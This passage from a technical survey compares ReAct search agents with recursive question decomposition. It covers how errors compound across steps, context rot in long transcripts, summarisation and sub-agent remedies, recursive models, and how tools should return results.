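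This is close to what a ReAct agent does, since both choose each step after reading the previous result. However, the decomposer gets only page titles and short answers. A separate model call reads the paragraphs, and it does not choose what to search for next.

Self-Ask is closer still to ReAct. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval by agents, describes the model as sending its follow-up questions to a search engine. The questions and their answers stay in one context, so Self-Ask decomposes the original question without building a tree of calls.

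A handler can split its subtask further. In a test on joining letters from several words, GPT-3 was bad at picking out a letter by its position in a word. Khot and colleagues replaced that handler with a small decomposer that first lists the letters with their positions and then picks one from the list. With this change, accuracy stayed close to 100% as the number of words grew. Chain of thought did worse even when its examples spelled out the same procedure, apparently because the model learns each subtask better from a separate prompt than from one long example.

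The method becomes recursive when a handler passes a smaller version of the task back to the same decomposer. Khot and colleagues tested this on reversing lists of words. The decomposer splits a list in half, sends each half to itself, and joins the two reversed halves in the opposite order. Once a list has about three items, an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt reverses it directly. The example lists had three to five items, and the test lists had up to ten. An early GPT-3 model with plain chain of thought failed on lists longer than its examples, while the recursive version did much better. Writing out the whole recursion as one chain of thought also failed, because the prompt became too long and convoluted. A stronger GPT-3 model could do the task without recursion, so the method mainly helped the weaker model.

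The number of calls this method makes grows in proportion to the list's length, because every piece of the list needs a call. Khot and colleagues give the number as proportional to the logarithm of the length, but that is how the number of layers grows.

Their question-answering tests covered HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, with 300 questions from each. The model was Codex, a GPT-3 model trained on code, or one of three smaller Flan-T5 models. They compared decomposition with answering from memory and with a single search that used the full question as the query. Decomposition beat answering from memory in every case, and it beat the single search in every case except Codex on HotpotQA, where the two were about equal. With decomposition, the largest Flan-T5 model (11 billion parameters) scored about as well as systems that used only Codex. However, a GPT-3-sized model still wrote the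 subquestions, because only models of that size reliably produced the required format.

The missing gain may have to do with the questions. Trivedi and colleagues compared Decomposed Prompting with their own interleaved retrieval and found that Decomposed Prompting did well on 2WikiMultihopQA but fell behind on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. They suspect that 2WikiMultihopQA has only a few question patterns, which a decomposer can learn from its examples, while the other two sets are more varied. This makes sense, because the 2WikiMultihopQA questions were generated from templates, while crowd workers wrote those in HotpotQA. HotpotQA also has many comparison questions, for which a single search is often enough.

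None of these tests compared decomposition with ReAct. They show that searching again with the results of the last search works better than searching once, but a ReAct agent searches repeatedly too.

### Subquestions that form a graph

Writing one subquestion at a time has a cost, because subquestions that don't depend on each other still have to wait their turn. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, avoid this by having the model write the whole split at once, with placeholders for the answers it doesn't have yet. For the Lost Gravity question, the split could be:

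- P-1: Who made Lost Gravity?
- P-2: In what country is {P-1} based?

A program called the scheduler waits for the answer to P-1, replaces the braces with "Mack Rides", and then sends out P-2. One worked example in the paper's prompt chains three subquestions, going from the Sultan of Brunei to the Sultan's brother to the person the brother married.

The scheduler also uses the placeholders to determine which subquestions can run in parallel. Suppose the question is whether the maker of Lost Gravity is older than the maker of another roller coaster. The two subquestions about who made each coaster can run at the same time. Each subquestion about when a company began can run once that company's name is known. An answer can also fill placeholders in several later subquestions. The subquestions then form a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows that never lead back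 to where they started. If the model writes a loop, in which two subquestions each need the other's answer, the scheduler stops with an error.

The tree has no fixed depth, because the model either marks each problem as simple enough to solve directly or splits it again. Each sub-call gets only the text of its own problem, without the original question or the other subquestions, so the prompt includes an instruction to copy all the necessary data into each subquestion. A merging call then combines the subanswers, with the parent problem in its prompt.

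Placeholders are limiting because the model fixes the wording of the subquestions before it has any answers. If the sub-call for the Sultan's brother returned several brothers, the scheduler would paste all of them into the next subquestion. In Decomposed Prompting, the decomposer would receive that unexpected answer before writing the next subquestion, so it could write a different one.

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested their method on two list tasks, rather than multi-hop questions, using Llama 3 70B. They compared it with chain of thought, sampled several times so that both methods used roughly the same amount of computation. The first task was to join one letter from each word of a list. When the prompts had no examples of this task, chain of thought did better on short lists, and decomposition overtook it somewhere between 10 and 20 words. The second task was to replace each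 word with its length and then reverse the list. The model can split this into two subproblems, with the answer to the first filling a placeholder in the second. Decomposition overtook chain of thought on this task between 5 and 7 words. Decomposition therefore did worse on easy problems and helped only when the model could no longer do the whole task in one go.

### How errors multiply

In a chain of subquestions, one wrong answer is usually enough to make the final answer wrong. Khot and colleagues give an example from a dataset of invented facts, in which the question asks which awards went to films written by people born in a certain year. One sub-call had to list the films of a writer named Haldron and found only two of the three. The next step never received the missing film, so the final answer left out one of the two awards, although every other step worked. Nearly all the errors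 they found on this dataset were wrong answers to simple subquestions rather than mistakes in splitting the question.

The *Factored Cognition Primer* illustrates the arithmetic with a word problem about sharing 96 cookies among 16 people. The solution has four steps, and Stuhlmüller and colleagues had GPT-3 estimate the probability that each step was correct, assuming that the earlier ones were. Multiplying the four estimates gives the probability that the whole solution is correct:

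0.76 × 0.57 × 0.51 × 0.83 = 0.18

This multiplication doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each estimate already takes the earlier steps as given. All four steps are correct, so the 0.18 measures GPT-3's uncertainty as a checker, not an error rate. It also shows how quickly moderate doubts about single steps compound into serious doubt about the whole.

EleutherAI, a language model research group, measured GPT-3's errors on nested arithmetic such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. The depth of a problem is the number of layers of operations the model has to work through in order. In one version of the test the model wrote out every step, and in the other it gave the result immediately.

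| Depth | With steps | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35% | 15.40% |
| 2 | 39.45% | 4.40% |
| 3 | 17.20% | 1.60% |

Accuracy with steps fell by about three quarters from depth 1 to depth 3, but at depth 3 it was still more than ten times the accuracy of direct answers. Generating more text does not by itself explain the gain, because scores fell slightly when EleutherAI padded the direct prompts with blanks to the same length. Multiplication does not explain all of the fall with depth. At depth 3, 46% of the outputs had a format error, such as a missing bracket or step, compared with 4.5% at depth 1.

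In this test the model wrote all its steps in one output, which resembles a chain of thought more than a tree. A second test was closer to recursive decomposition. It defined one function through two copies of another, which used two copies of a third. One kind of prompt had GPT-3 list the values it needed, and another had it combine them. Accuracy was 22.0% at depth 1, 5.7% at depth 2 and 0.9% at depth 3, compared with 2.8%, 0.6% and 0% for direct answers. The fall is steeper because the number of steps doubles with each layer.

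Splitting a question into steps also doesn't help if the model can't do the steps. On MathQA, a set of word problems with five answer options each, GPT-3 scored between 21% and 22%, barely above guessing, with or without worked solutions in its prompt. EleutherAI suspects that the solutions skipped the hard part, which is getting from the words to the right calculation. Current models can do such arithmetic easily, but splitting longer tasks still doesn't help them when they can't do the steps.

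Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues turn this into a condition for when decomposition is worth it. For a single layer of w subquestions, the probability of a correct answer is

P(tree) = s × m × a₁ × a₂ × … × a_w

where s is the probability that the split is right, m is the probability that the merging call combines the answers correctly, and each a is the probability that a subanswer is right. Let q be the probability that the model answers the original question correctly without splitting. All the factors are at most 1, so decomposition can help only if s × m is greater than q. Every subquestion also has to be easier for the model than the original question.

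For example, suppose splitting and merging are each right 95% of the time, and each of two subanswers is right 90% of the time. The tree is right 73% of the time, which is much better than answering directly if direct answers are right 50% of the time, but worse if they are right 80% of the time. If direct answers are right 95% of the time, the tree does worse even with perfect subanswers, because 0.95 × 0.95 is about 0.90. A better model may also split and merge better, but the easier it finds the question, the less it can gain from the tree.

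Their measurements on the letter task, with general examples in the prompts, show how far the result can fall below the accuracy of the steps:

| Words in the list | Splits correct | Merges correct | Leaf answers correct | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 97% | 93% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 92% | 71% |
| 50 | 100% | 93% | 92% | 42% |
| 90 | 100% | 81% | 90% | 11% |

Each problem with 90 words took about 26 calls, and a single wrong letter made the final answer wrong. Accuracy was much higher when the prompts contained worked examples of the letter task itself, with 45% of final answers correct at 90 words and 84% at 70 words.

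The letter task is an extreme case because every piece must be right for the answer to be right. The creatine question is at the other extreme, since a poor definition of cognition would hardly change the final answer and several of the subanswers overlapped. Multi-hop chains are closer to the letter task, but they are short. At 95% accuracy per step, a four-hop chain would be right 81% of the time, while a tree of 37 calls that all had to be right would succeed only 15% of the time.

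### Checking and repeating steps

Christiano and colleagues found in 2018 that accuracy fell slightly with each added layer of recursion, because every layer needs several correct answers from the layer below. This happened even though their program already used the usual remedies, which are adding calls that catch errors and asking the same question more than once. In their shortest-path task, the program asks the model for the first stop on the route from x to y, then gets a second candidate by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of x. It discards any candidate that isn't directly connected to x. If both remain, it asks how far each is from y and keeps the closer one. When subanswers are inconsistent or inconclusive, the program can return a question mark instead of a guess.

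Repeating sub-calls can be very effective when their errors are independent. If a sub-call is right 90% of the time, a chain of four is right about 66% of the time. If the program asks each subquestion three times and takes the majority answer, each hop is right about 97% of the time and the chain about 89%, with three times as many sub-calls. But three calls that read the same misleading page will probably agree on the same wrong answer, and if a model is usually wrong about something, a majority vote makes it wrong even more often.

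Checking helps only if the checker is reliable. In the tutorial, GPT-3 rightly gave "Munich" a near-zero probability of being the capital of Germany. But it gave the correct answer to the cookie problem only a 7% chance of being right, and 32% when the prompt included the full solution. A program that trusted these checks would have rejected a correct answer. A step is often easier to check when there is something to compare it with. A sub-call that returns "Mack Rides" as the maker of Lost Gravity can also return the sentence where it found this, so that another call or a person can check the claim against the text.

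The call that combines the answers can also repair mistakes. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues explicitly allow it to correct the subanswers. In one run, the decomposer left a list of words out of its subproblems, so one sub-call returned a request for the missing list and the other returned a message that there was nothing to reverse. The merging call detected the mistake and solved the whole problem itself. The formula above doesn't hold after such a repair, because the result no longer depends on the subanswers. But the merging call could do this only because the original problem contained the list. If a sub-call returned the wrong manufacturer for Lost Gravity, nothing in the question would reveal the error.

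The parent call can catch more mistakes if it gets the evidence along with the answers. *Probabilistic Tree-of-thought Reasoning for Answering Knowledge-intensive Complex Questions* (2023) describes a tree in which each call above the leaves reads the paragraphs it retrieved and those from every call below it. When the researchers left out the paragraphs from below, scores fell on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The method also gives a split less influence on the final answer when the model was less certain about it.

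## What each model call can see

ReAct assumes that everything the agent finds fits in one context window, and that the model can still use it once the transcript is long. Decomposition assumes that the model can understand a subquestion without seeing the rest of the work, and that the parent call can use the answer without seeing the pages it came from.

### How much text each design reads

A ReAct agent rereads its whole transcript at every turn. Suppose the prompt has p tokens and each turn adds s tokens of thoughts, actions and observations. Turn t then reads p + s(t − 1) tokens, and a run of T turns reads

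Tp + sT(T − 1)/2 tokens.

With a 1,000-token prompt and 20 turns of 2,000 tokens each, the model reads 400,000 tokens in total. The last call is the longest, at 39,000 tokens. The second term grows with the square of T, so over 100 turns the model reads 10 million tokens, and the last call is 199,000 tokens long.

Suppose four sub-agents, which are sub-calls that can use tools and take several steps, share the same work, taking five turns each. Each one reads 25,000 tokens, for a total of 100,000, and no call is longer than 9,000 tokens. The root adds two short calls, one to split the question and one to combine the answers.

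This arithmetic leaves out several things that reduce the saving. For example, sub-agents can't use each other's results, so two of them may run the same search. If each sub-agent needed ten turns instead of five, the four would read 400,000 tokens, which would eliminate the saving.

If the subquestions depend on each other, as in the Lost Gravity example, decomposition still saves tokens, but the sub-agents have to run one after another. The root may also need an extra call between them to write the next subquestion.

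Finally, many providers charge less for cached text, the part at the start of a prompt that the server already processed in an earlier call. A ReAct transcript changes only at its end, so nearly all of it qualifies. In the example, only 39,000 of the 400,000 tokens are new. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the ReAct run costs as much as 75,100 full-price tokens and the four sub-agents as much as 42,400. The ReAct run then costs about 1.8 times as much as the sub-agents, instead of 4 times as much.

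### Context rot in search agents

Models often become less accurate as the text in one call gets longer, even if it fits in the window. Researchers call this context rot. The clearest test is to keep the task the same and add text. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes a December 2025 study that did this with web agents. The agents' success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task came inside a longer history, although the information they needed was still in the window.

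*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how search agents fail. It tested four open models with context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens on the BrowseComp, BrowseComp-Plus and xbench-DeepSearch question sets. Each run was a plain ReAct loop of up to 100 turns. Another model then sorted the endings into four types: the agent gave up, answered despite expressing doubt in its reasoning, answered with confidence, or never answered.

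The agents mostly failed by stopping too early. On BrowseComp, Qwen3.5 gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer in 53.4% of runs, and GLM-4.7 did so in 58.2%. They averaged only 22 and 28 tool calls per run, respectively, and no run ended because it ran out of turns or context space. These early stops became more common as the transcripts grew.

Xia and colleagues ran each question five times to check whether long transcripts go with failure only because hard questions take longer. Even on questions that a model usually got right, many of its failed runs ended with it giving up or giving a doubtful answer. Among transcripts of similar length, the model was more likely to stop this way if more of its steps had made no progress. A record of failed searches seems to make the model less likely to keep searching. Telling it to continue, up to twice per run, barely helped. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp,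 the rate of such endings fell only from 58.2% to 57.8%.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, concludes instead that performance declines because of the number of steps, not the length of the context. The study gave each model the same artificial tasks, such as tracking account balances through a series of operations, in three ways. The first kept the full history, the second kept only recent history and a short carried-over state, and the third put all the operations into a single prompt. In all three, success fell as the number of operations grew, but it fell fastest with the shortened history.

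The two results are compatible because the tasks are different. In the bookkeeping tasks, nearly every line of the history matters and there were at most 32 operations, so shortening the history mostly removed information the model needed. In a search transcript, much of the text comes from useless pages. Mittal also used older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. But one of Mittal's tasks is close to multi-hop search. The agent had to follow a hidden chain and could find each link only by inspecting the one before. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with two links, and none succeeded more than a third of the time with sixteen. Keeping the context short doesn't address this kind of failure, because the agent can still go wrong at each step.

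A longer context window can still help a strong model. *EdgeBench* (2026) compared two versions of Claude Opus 4.8, with windows of 200,000 and one million tokens, on 42 tasks that ran for up to 12 hours. Both could save notes and files outside the context. The version with the longer window scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. Training can also improve how well a model uses long text. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) reports that training a small search agent on long-text reasoning raised its BrowseComp score by 7 points, although the training did not involve searching.

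### Deleting or summarising the transcript

The simplest way to keep old text from causing problems is to delete it. The ReAct agents in *REDSearcher* (2026) and *SearchArt* (2026) use a method called "discard-all", which, like the *Jais 3* scaffold, deletes all earlier tool calls and results once the transcript passes a set length. Deleting them makes room for new searches, but the agent loses what it had found and starts again from the question.

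A milder version deletes only the older results. In *LexiHorizon* (2026), the 95th percentile of context length across runs fell from about 121,000 tokens to 28,000 for an agent trained this way, even though it made 54.9 tool calls per question instead of 29.5.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSum*, replace the old text with a summary. The agent runs as a normal ReAct loop until the transcript gets close to the context limit. The scaffold then sends the whole transcript to a second model, which writes a summary s containing the evidence so far, what is still missing and what to try next. The new context contains only the original question q and the summary:

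(q, all thoughts, actions and observations) → (q, s)

The agent continues from there, and the scaffold repeats the process whenever the context fills up. In principle the run can go on indefinitely, but Wu and colleagues limited it to 60 tool calls in most tests.

The ReSum paper tested its summarising method on three sizes of WebSailor, a search agent with a limit of 32,000 tokens, using BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart and GAIA, a set of questions that require searching and other tools. The average gain over plain ReAct depended heavily on which model wrote the summaries. It was 0.6 points with an ordinary 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 4.5 points with the same model after training on more than 9,000 summaries, and 7.2 points with the larger GPT-OSS-120B. Better compression may not explain all of the gain, since the summaries also suggest next steps and a strong summariser can do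 part of a weak agent's reasoning.

The gain also shrinks when the agent has a larger context limit. Wu and colleagues ran a stronger agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on BrowseComp with different context limits, and allowed more tool calls at higher limits.

| Context limit | Tool calls allowed | ReAct | ReSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 40 | 27.7% | 34.5% |
| 48,000 tokens | 60 | 32.8% | 38.2% |
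| 64,000 tokens | 80 | 36.3% | 40.3% |
| 96,000 tokens | 100 | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| 128,000 tokens | 120 | 42.2% | 44.5% |

In this test a ReAct run ended when its context was full, while ReSum could keep searching. Much of ReSum's advantage at 32,000 tokens may therefore come from the extra searches rather than from the model reading a shorter text.

Xia and colleagues compared several of these repairs on the same questions, all with a limit of 100 turns. They also tested FoldAgent, in which the main agent can hand a task to a sub-agent and gets back only a summary of the result. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three benchmarks and the average number of tool calls per question on BrowseComp.

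| Method | Qwen3.5 accuracy | Qwen3.5 tool calls | GLM-4.7 accuracy | GLM-4.7 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct | 54.4% | 21.7 | 51.8% | 27.7 |
| Summary at a length limit | 59.3% | 57.7 | 60.4% | 62.8 |
| Delete all tool results except the last | 60.3% | 40.8 | 59.5% | 46.3 |
| Keep only the last three turns in full | 60.1% | 40.5 | 59.9% | 50.3 |
| Keep the last three turns, with summaries | 62.9% | 46.8 | 60.2% | 50.1 |
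| Sub-agents (FoldAgent) | 64.9% | 57.4 | 57.5% | 65.8 |

Every repair beat plain ReAct but used far more tool calls. Xia and colleagues conclude that the repairs work by getting the agent to keep searching. With summaries, Qwen3.5 almost stopped giving up on BrowseComp, but 38% of its runs then reached the turn limit without an answer. Summarising more often increased tool calls without improving accuracy much. On BrowseComp, a limit of 32,000 tokens led to 57.7 tool calls and 46.6% accuracy, while a limit of 64,000 led to 41.7 calls and 45.0% accuracy. The difference in accuracy is within the variation between runs.

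Sub-agents were the best method for Qwen3.5 but the worst of the repairs for GLM-4.7. Xia and colleagues attribute this to Qwen3.5 being the stronger agent, because the main agent has to decide when to delegate and what to ask. The two models score only 2.6 points apart with plain ReAct, which is weak evidence that stronger agents benefit more from sub-agents, though another model in their tests fitted the pattern.

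Another option is to run the unmodified loop several times. Xia and colleagues ran plain ReAct eight times per question, threw out the runs that gave up or expressed doubt, and took the most common remaining answer. This scored 69.4% with Qwen3.5, higher than any single run in the table, but it needs many more searches. When the other methods were also allowed several runs and the number of tool calls was held equal, the best repair did better on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus. On xbench-DeepSearch, where the agents gave up less often, repeated ReAct did as well or better.

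### What a summary can lose

A summariser has to choose what to keep before it is clear what later steps will need. An example question from Wu and colleagues asks for a literary work based on a painter whose father died of heart disease, who had an elder sister and five children, and who had three more relationships after the marriage broke down. Suppose the agent reads an early page about a painter that mentions an elder sister but not the father. The summary might list the painter as unconfirmed and leave out the sister. If a later page gives the father's cause of death, the agent can no longer tell how many of the clues fit. It has to go back to the first page, assuming the summary kept the address.

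A summary may also leave out failed searches because they contain no evidence for the answer, and the agent is then likely to repeat them. But a long record of failures seems to make agents give up. A short list of what the agent has already tried would avoid both problems.

*T1* (2026), a paper on training agents that work in a computer terminal, describes a training run in which compaction failed. The scaffold asked for summaries too long for the space available, so 98.3% of the compaction attempts failed and the agents continued with a short fragment of their history. They repeated work they had already finished, and their average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. The failure was easy to miss because the agents still produced results and received rewards, and extra turns can also be a sign of useful work.

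### DeReAct's rewritten state

*DeReAct* (Vohra, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) updates the agent's notes after every action. One model call, the Brain, chooses the next action, as in ReAct. A second, the Critic, can block the action before it runs. After each action, a third call, the Context Manager, replaces the notes, a short text called the STATE, with a new version. The STATE may contain only facts that the tools returned, so a guess in one of the Brain's thoughts shouldn't turn into an established fact. When the Brain proposes a final answer, the Context Manager decides whether the STATE supports it, and if it doesn't, the run continues.

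The Brain also gets the first five steps of the raw transcript and the most recent 20 or 45. The steps in between are available only through the STATE.

On GAIA, this raised the share of correct answers by 6.5 points for Qwen3-Coder-480B, 4.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.0 for Claude Opus 4.5. Only the Qwen gain was statistically significant. Most of it came from the Context Manager, which added 4.9 points without the Critic, but the test doesn't separate the effect of the rewritten notes from that of the veto on unsupported answers. Opus's answers were better supported, even though its gain in accuracy wasn't significant. A separate model judged the evidence complete in 69.7% of runs, up from 61.3% with ReAct, and the agent reported guessing in 15.1%, down from 21.0%.

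The usefulness of the notes depended on which model wrote them. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 managed the context for Opus, with the longer raw history, accuracy on GAIA was 5 points below plain ReAct. When Opus was its own Context Manager, accuracy was 1 point above ReAct. Even the notes Opus wrote did not fully replace the missing steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Opus with its own notes scored 2.4 points below ReAct when it had 25 raw steps and 0.3 points below when it had 50.

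On GAIA, the average DeReAct run with Opus cost about 2.9 times as much as a ReAct run. With Qwen, the median cost rose from 1 cent for ReAct to 35 cents for DeReAct, and some DeReAct runs reached the 1,000-step limit because the Context Manager kept rejecting the answer. Vohra and colleagues calculated these costs without discounts for cached text. With those discounts, the difference would probably be larger, because DeReAct changes the middle of its prompt at each step and ReAct doesn't.

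### What a stack of calls can compute

Summaries and sub-calls both keep the context short. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, ICML 2026) compares what each can do for an idealised language model with two extra commands. `call` pauses the current context and starts a new one that contains only a subquestion. `return` deletes the new context and adds only its answer to the paused one.

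A sub-call can make calls of its own, so the paused contexts form a call stack, like a pile of unfinished worksheets in which the model reads only the top sheet. The local space is the length of the longest context in the stack. Let S(n) be the limit on local space for an input of n tokens, with S(n) at least n so that the input fits. Yang, Srebro and Li show that the limit allows very different amounts of computation:

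| Design | What it can solve with contexts of about S(n) tokens |
|---|---|
| One growing transcript | At most, problems that take about S(n)² steps |
| One context with summaries, or sub-calls with a fixed maximum depth | Problems that need about S(n) cells of memory |
| Sub-calls with no limit on depth | Problems that take up to exp(O(S(n))) steps |

Here exp(O(S(n))) means a number that grows exponentially with S(n). A single growing transcript would have to be exponentially long to solve all the problems in the last row.

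The proof shows how a stack of calls can simulate a computer without writing down the computer's whole memory. It uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a row of memory cells, a head positioned over one cell at a time, and an internal state. At each step, the machine reads the cell under the head, and a fixed rule gives the symbol to write there, the direction to move the head, and the next state.

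To find the machine's state after t steps, a call uses two subquestions to find the state and the symbol under the head after t − 1 steps. It applies the rule to the two answers and returns the result. To find the contents of cell p after t steps, a call first uses a subquestion to find where the head was one step earlier. If the head was over another cell, cell p hasn't changed, so the call uses another subquestion to find its contents after t − 1 steps. If the head was over cell p, the call works out what the machine wrote there. Each subquestion goes back one step, until t = 0 and the call can read the answer from the input.

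Each context stays short because it contains only the input, the numbers t and p, and a few short answers. A step number of one million takes 20 binary digits, and one trillion takes 40. The model reads only the top context on the stack, even when the stack is a million contexts deep.

The result assumes that every call is correct. Yang, Srebro and Li prove that some Transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) can make every call correctly, but not that training would produce one. The basic method is also very slow because different calls repeat the same subquestions. Imitating T steps can take on the order of 4ᵀ calls unless the program stores and reuses the answers.

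Recursion also doesn't shorten the text a call must read. If the answer is in a long document, some call still has to find the right passage, so other systems store the document in a variable and search it with code.

The theorem has limited relevance to current search agents. An agent with one layer of sub-agents has a fixed depth, so in theory an agent with summaries can solve any problem that it can. A four-hop question is also far below these limits. The differences between sub-agents and summaries in the tests by Xia and colleagues must therefore come from how well the models handle each format.

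Yang, Srebro and Li also trained three small models with the same architecture on the same worked solutions for Go positions on a 4×4 board. One read the full transcript of the solution so far, one erased finished parts and kept their results, and the third, the recursive model, used `call` and `return`. On positions with longer solutions than those in training, the recursive model predicted every token correctly for 38.5% of positions, compared with 5.6% for the model that erased finished parts and 1.0% for the one with the full transcript. The recursive model's context never exceeded 54 tokens, while the full transcript reached 16,356.

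### How hiding text prevents shortcuts

Surprisingly, the model with the full transcript did much worse than the recursive model, even though it had all the same information and more. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) attributes this to coincidences in the extra text. During training, something elsewhere in the transcript may happen to match the right answer, and a model can learn to copy it instead of solving the subproblem. Copying then fails when the match no longer holds.

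This was tested on nested arithmetic in which only the last digit counts, such as add(square(double(2)), 1). Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which counts as 6, and adding 1 gives 7. Two identical six-layer Transformers were trained on the same worked solutions. One always read the full solution so far, as in a chain of thought, while the other, the recursive model, read only the text of the current subproblem. With enough training examples, both became nearly perfect on new problems of the same kind, but the recursive model needed fewer examples.

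The results were very different on longer problems. The training solutions had up to 595 tokens.

| Length of the test solution | Current subproblem only | Full solution so far |
|---|---|---|
| Half to all of the training limit | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times the limit | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

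Scores near 10% are about what guessing among ten possible digits would give. The recursive model got worse only on the longest problems, where some subproblems were longer than any in training.

Yang, Li and colleagues tested whether shortcuts could cause such failures by planting some. In one experiment, a value from deep inside the solution always equalled the final answer during training, but no longer did in the test. The model with the full solution gave the planted value 92.7% of the time and was right only 7.0% of the time. The recursive model, which didn't have that value in its context, was right 87.3% of the time. Across all six kinds of shortcut they planted, the recursive model scored at least 86%, while the model with the full solution never scored above 15%.

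They also prove a general version of this, assuming that a learner picks the shortest rule that fits its training examples. Suppose a rule that uses the full text fits, and is shorter than any fitting rule that uses only the current subproblem. Then that rule must get at least one training subproblem right in its original surroundings but wrong when it appears alone. Otherwise, the rule would also fit with only the subproblem as its input, which contradicts the assumption that it is shorter than any such rule.

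The guarantee covers only subproblems that appeared in training and whose answers depend on nothing outside their own text. It doesn't cover "In what country is that maker based?", because the maker is identified elsewhere. The experiments used small models trained from scratch on arithmetic with exact answers, whereas a large model prompted to split a question has already learned from full transcripts of many kinds. The result is therefore mainly evidence about how to train decomposers, and may have little bearing on whether prompting an existing model to decompose questions will make it more accurate.

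### Evidence that isolation hides

The isolation that hides misleading text can also hide evidence that should change the plan. In the question about the bread-science publication, one clue is that a co-author was an assistant professor in West Bengal. Suppose a sub-agent gets only the subquestion "Which food scientists were assistant professors in West Bengal?" It might open a staff page that also lists a publication about bread. Because the subquestion didn't ask about publications, the sub-agent returns a list of names without mentioning it. In a ReAct run, the transcript would contain both the page and the original question, so the next thought could follow up on the publication.

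Isolation can also keep a bad plan going. If a sub-agent finds evidence that the parent has identified the wrong roller coaster, it may still answer only the question it received. The parent then gets a clear answer and no indication of the mistake.

Sub-agents can return evidence along with their answers, and this seems to add a manageable number of tokens. If each of the four sub-agents in the earlier example returned 2,000 tokens of evidence, the root's last call would contain about 9,000 tokens, no more than the longest sub-agent call. But a sub-agent can only select the right evidence if its prompt explains what the evidence is for. One remedy is to include the original question in every sub-call, as Yang, Srebro and Li did when they trained a model to solve logic puzzles recursively. For most multi-hop questions, this adds only a sentence or two to each prompt.

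## What each design needs from its tools

The two designs need different things from their tools because a ReAct agent reads every search result itself, while the parent call in a decomposer usually gets only the answers to its subquestions.

### Search results and finished answers

The basic ReAct loop waits for each observation before the model writes its next thought, so a slow tool delays everything after it. In a run with 20 searches, a tool that takes ten seconds per search adds more than three minutes.

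Tool results should also be short, because the model rereads them at every later turn. A 5,000-token page returned at turn 1 of 20 adds 95,000 input tokens over the remaining 19 turns. The Wikipedia tool in the original ReAct agent avoided this by returning only the first five sentences of a page.

The scaffold has to return errors to the model as text it can act on. If a page doesn't exist, for example, the scaffold can add "Could not find that page" to the transcript instead of ending the run, so the model can try something else.

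Adding tools can make an agent less accurate, since the model has to choose among them at every step. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, added tools one at a time to GPT-3.5 agents answering HotpotQA questions. Accuracy rose briefly when they added Google but generally fell as the number of tools grew. They examined 20 questions that one agent answered correctly with two tools and incorrectly with seven. In 17 of them, the model had misused a tool, for example by searching for a celebrity on Yelp, a business review site.

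A decomposer instead needs a function that takes a question and returns an answer. The *Factored Cognition Primer* has three such functions, for web search, Python calculations and written-out reasoning, and each takes one string and returns another. Its recursive `answer` function does the same, but also takes a depth setting, so a program can replace a single search with a tree of subquestions without changing the code that calls it.

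The web-search function in the *Primer* works in three steps:

1. A model call reads the question and writes one search query.
2. The program sends the query to Google and turns the results into a list of titles, links and snippets.
3. A second model call reads the question, the query and the list, and writes an answer.

This function never opens a page or runs a second search. If every leaf of a tree used it, the tree could answer questions about current events, and no call above the leaves would have to process search results.

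| | Tool in a ReAct loop | Function that a decomposer calls |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A query or command, such as `search[Mack Rides]` | A complete question, such as "In what country is Mack Rides based?" |
| Output | Text that the model still has to interpret | A finished answer |
| Long results | Lengthen every later call | Lengthen only the sub-call |
| Slow results | Delay every later step | Overlap if the subquestions are independent |
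| Failed search | Appears in the transcript | Doesn't reach the parent unless the answer mentions it |

### When a search finds nothing

One worked example in the ReAct prompt shows how to recover from a failed search. The question is which documentary is about Finnish rock groups, *Adam Clayton Powell* or *The Saimaa Gesture*. The agent searches for "Adam Clayton Powell", but the tool can't find that page and returns a list of similar names, including "Adam Clayton Powell (film)". The agent searches for the film, reads that it is about an American politician, and answers *The Saimaa Gesture* by elimination.

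The model doesn't always recover this well. Yao and colleagues found that when a search returned nothing useful, PaLM often lost its line of reasoning and then had trouble rewording the search.

The *Primer* function searches only once, so it can't recover from a failed search. If Google returns nothing, the prompt for the second model call contains "No results found" in place of the results, along with an instruction to use the results "if helpful". The model still has to write an answer, and it may admit that it found nothing, answer from memory, or guess.

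If the subquestion is "In what country is Mack Rides based?" and the model guesses the Netherlands, the function returns only that guess. The parent's prompt lists it under "relevant background information", next to answers that may have come from good sources. The failed query and the "No results found" message stay in the leaf, so nothing in the parent's prompt shows that this answer is less reliable than the others.

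An answer can cause trouble even when it admits that it is incomplete. Stuhlmüller and colleagues tried the function on a question about how many people went to the beach in San Francisco on a certain day in September 2022. GPT-3 searched for the beach weather on that date, then answered that it couldn't find an exact answer, but that the weather looked nice and the beaches would be busy. A person will notice the admission, but a program that expects a number can't use this answer, and a parent call might keep the claim about busy beaches and drop the admission.

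One remedy is to return a status with the answer, such as "found", "not found" or "from memory". Another is to let the leaf reword its query and search again, which makes it a small ReAct agent.

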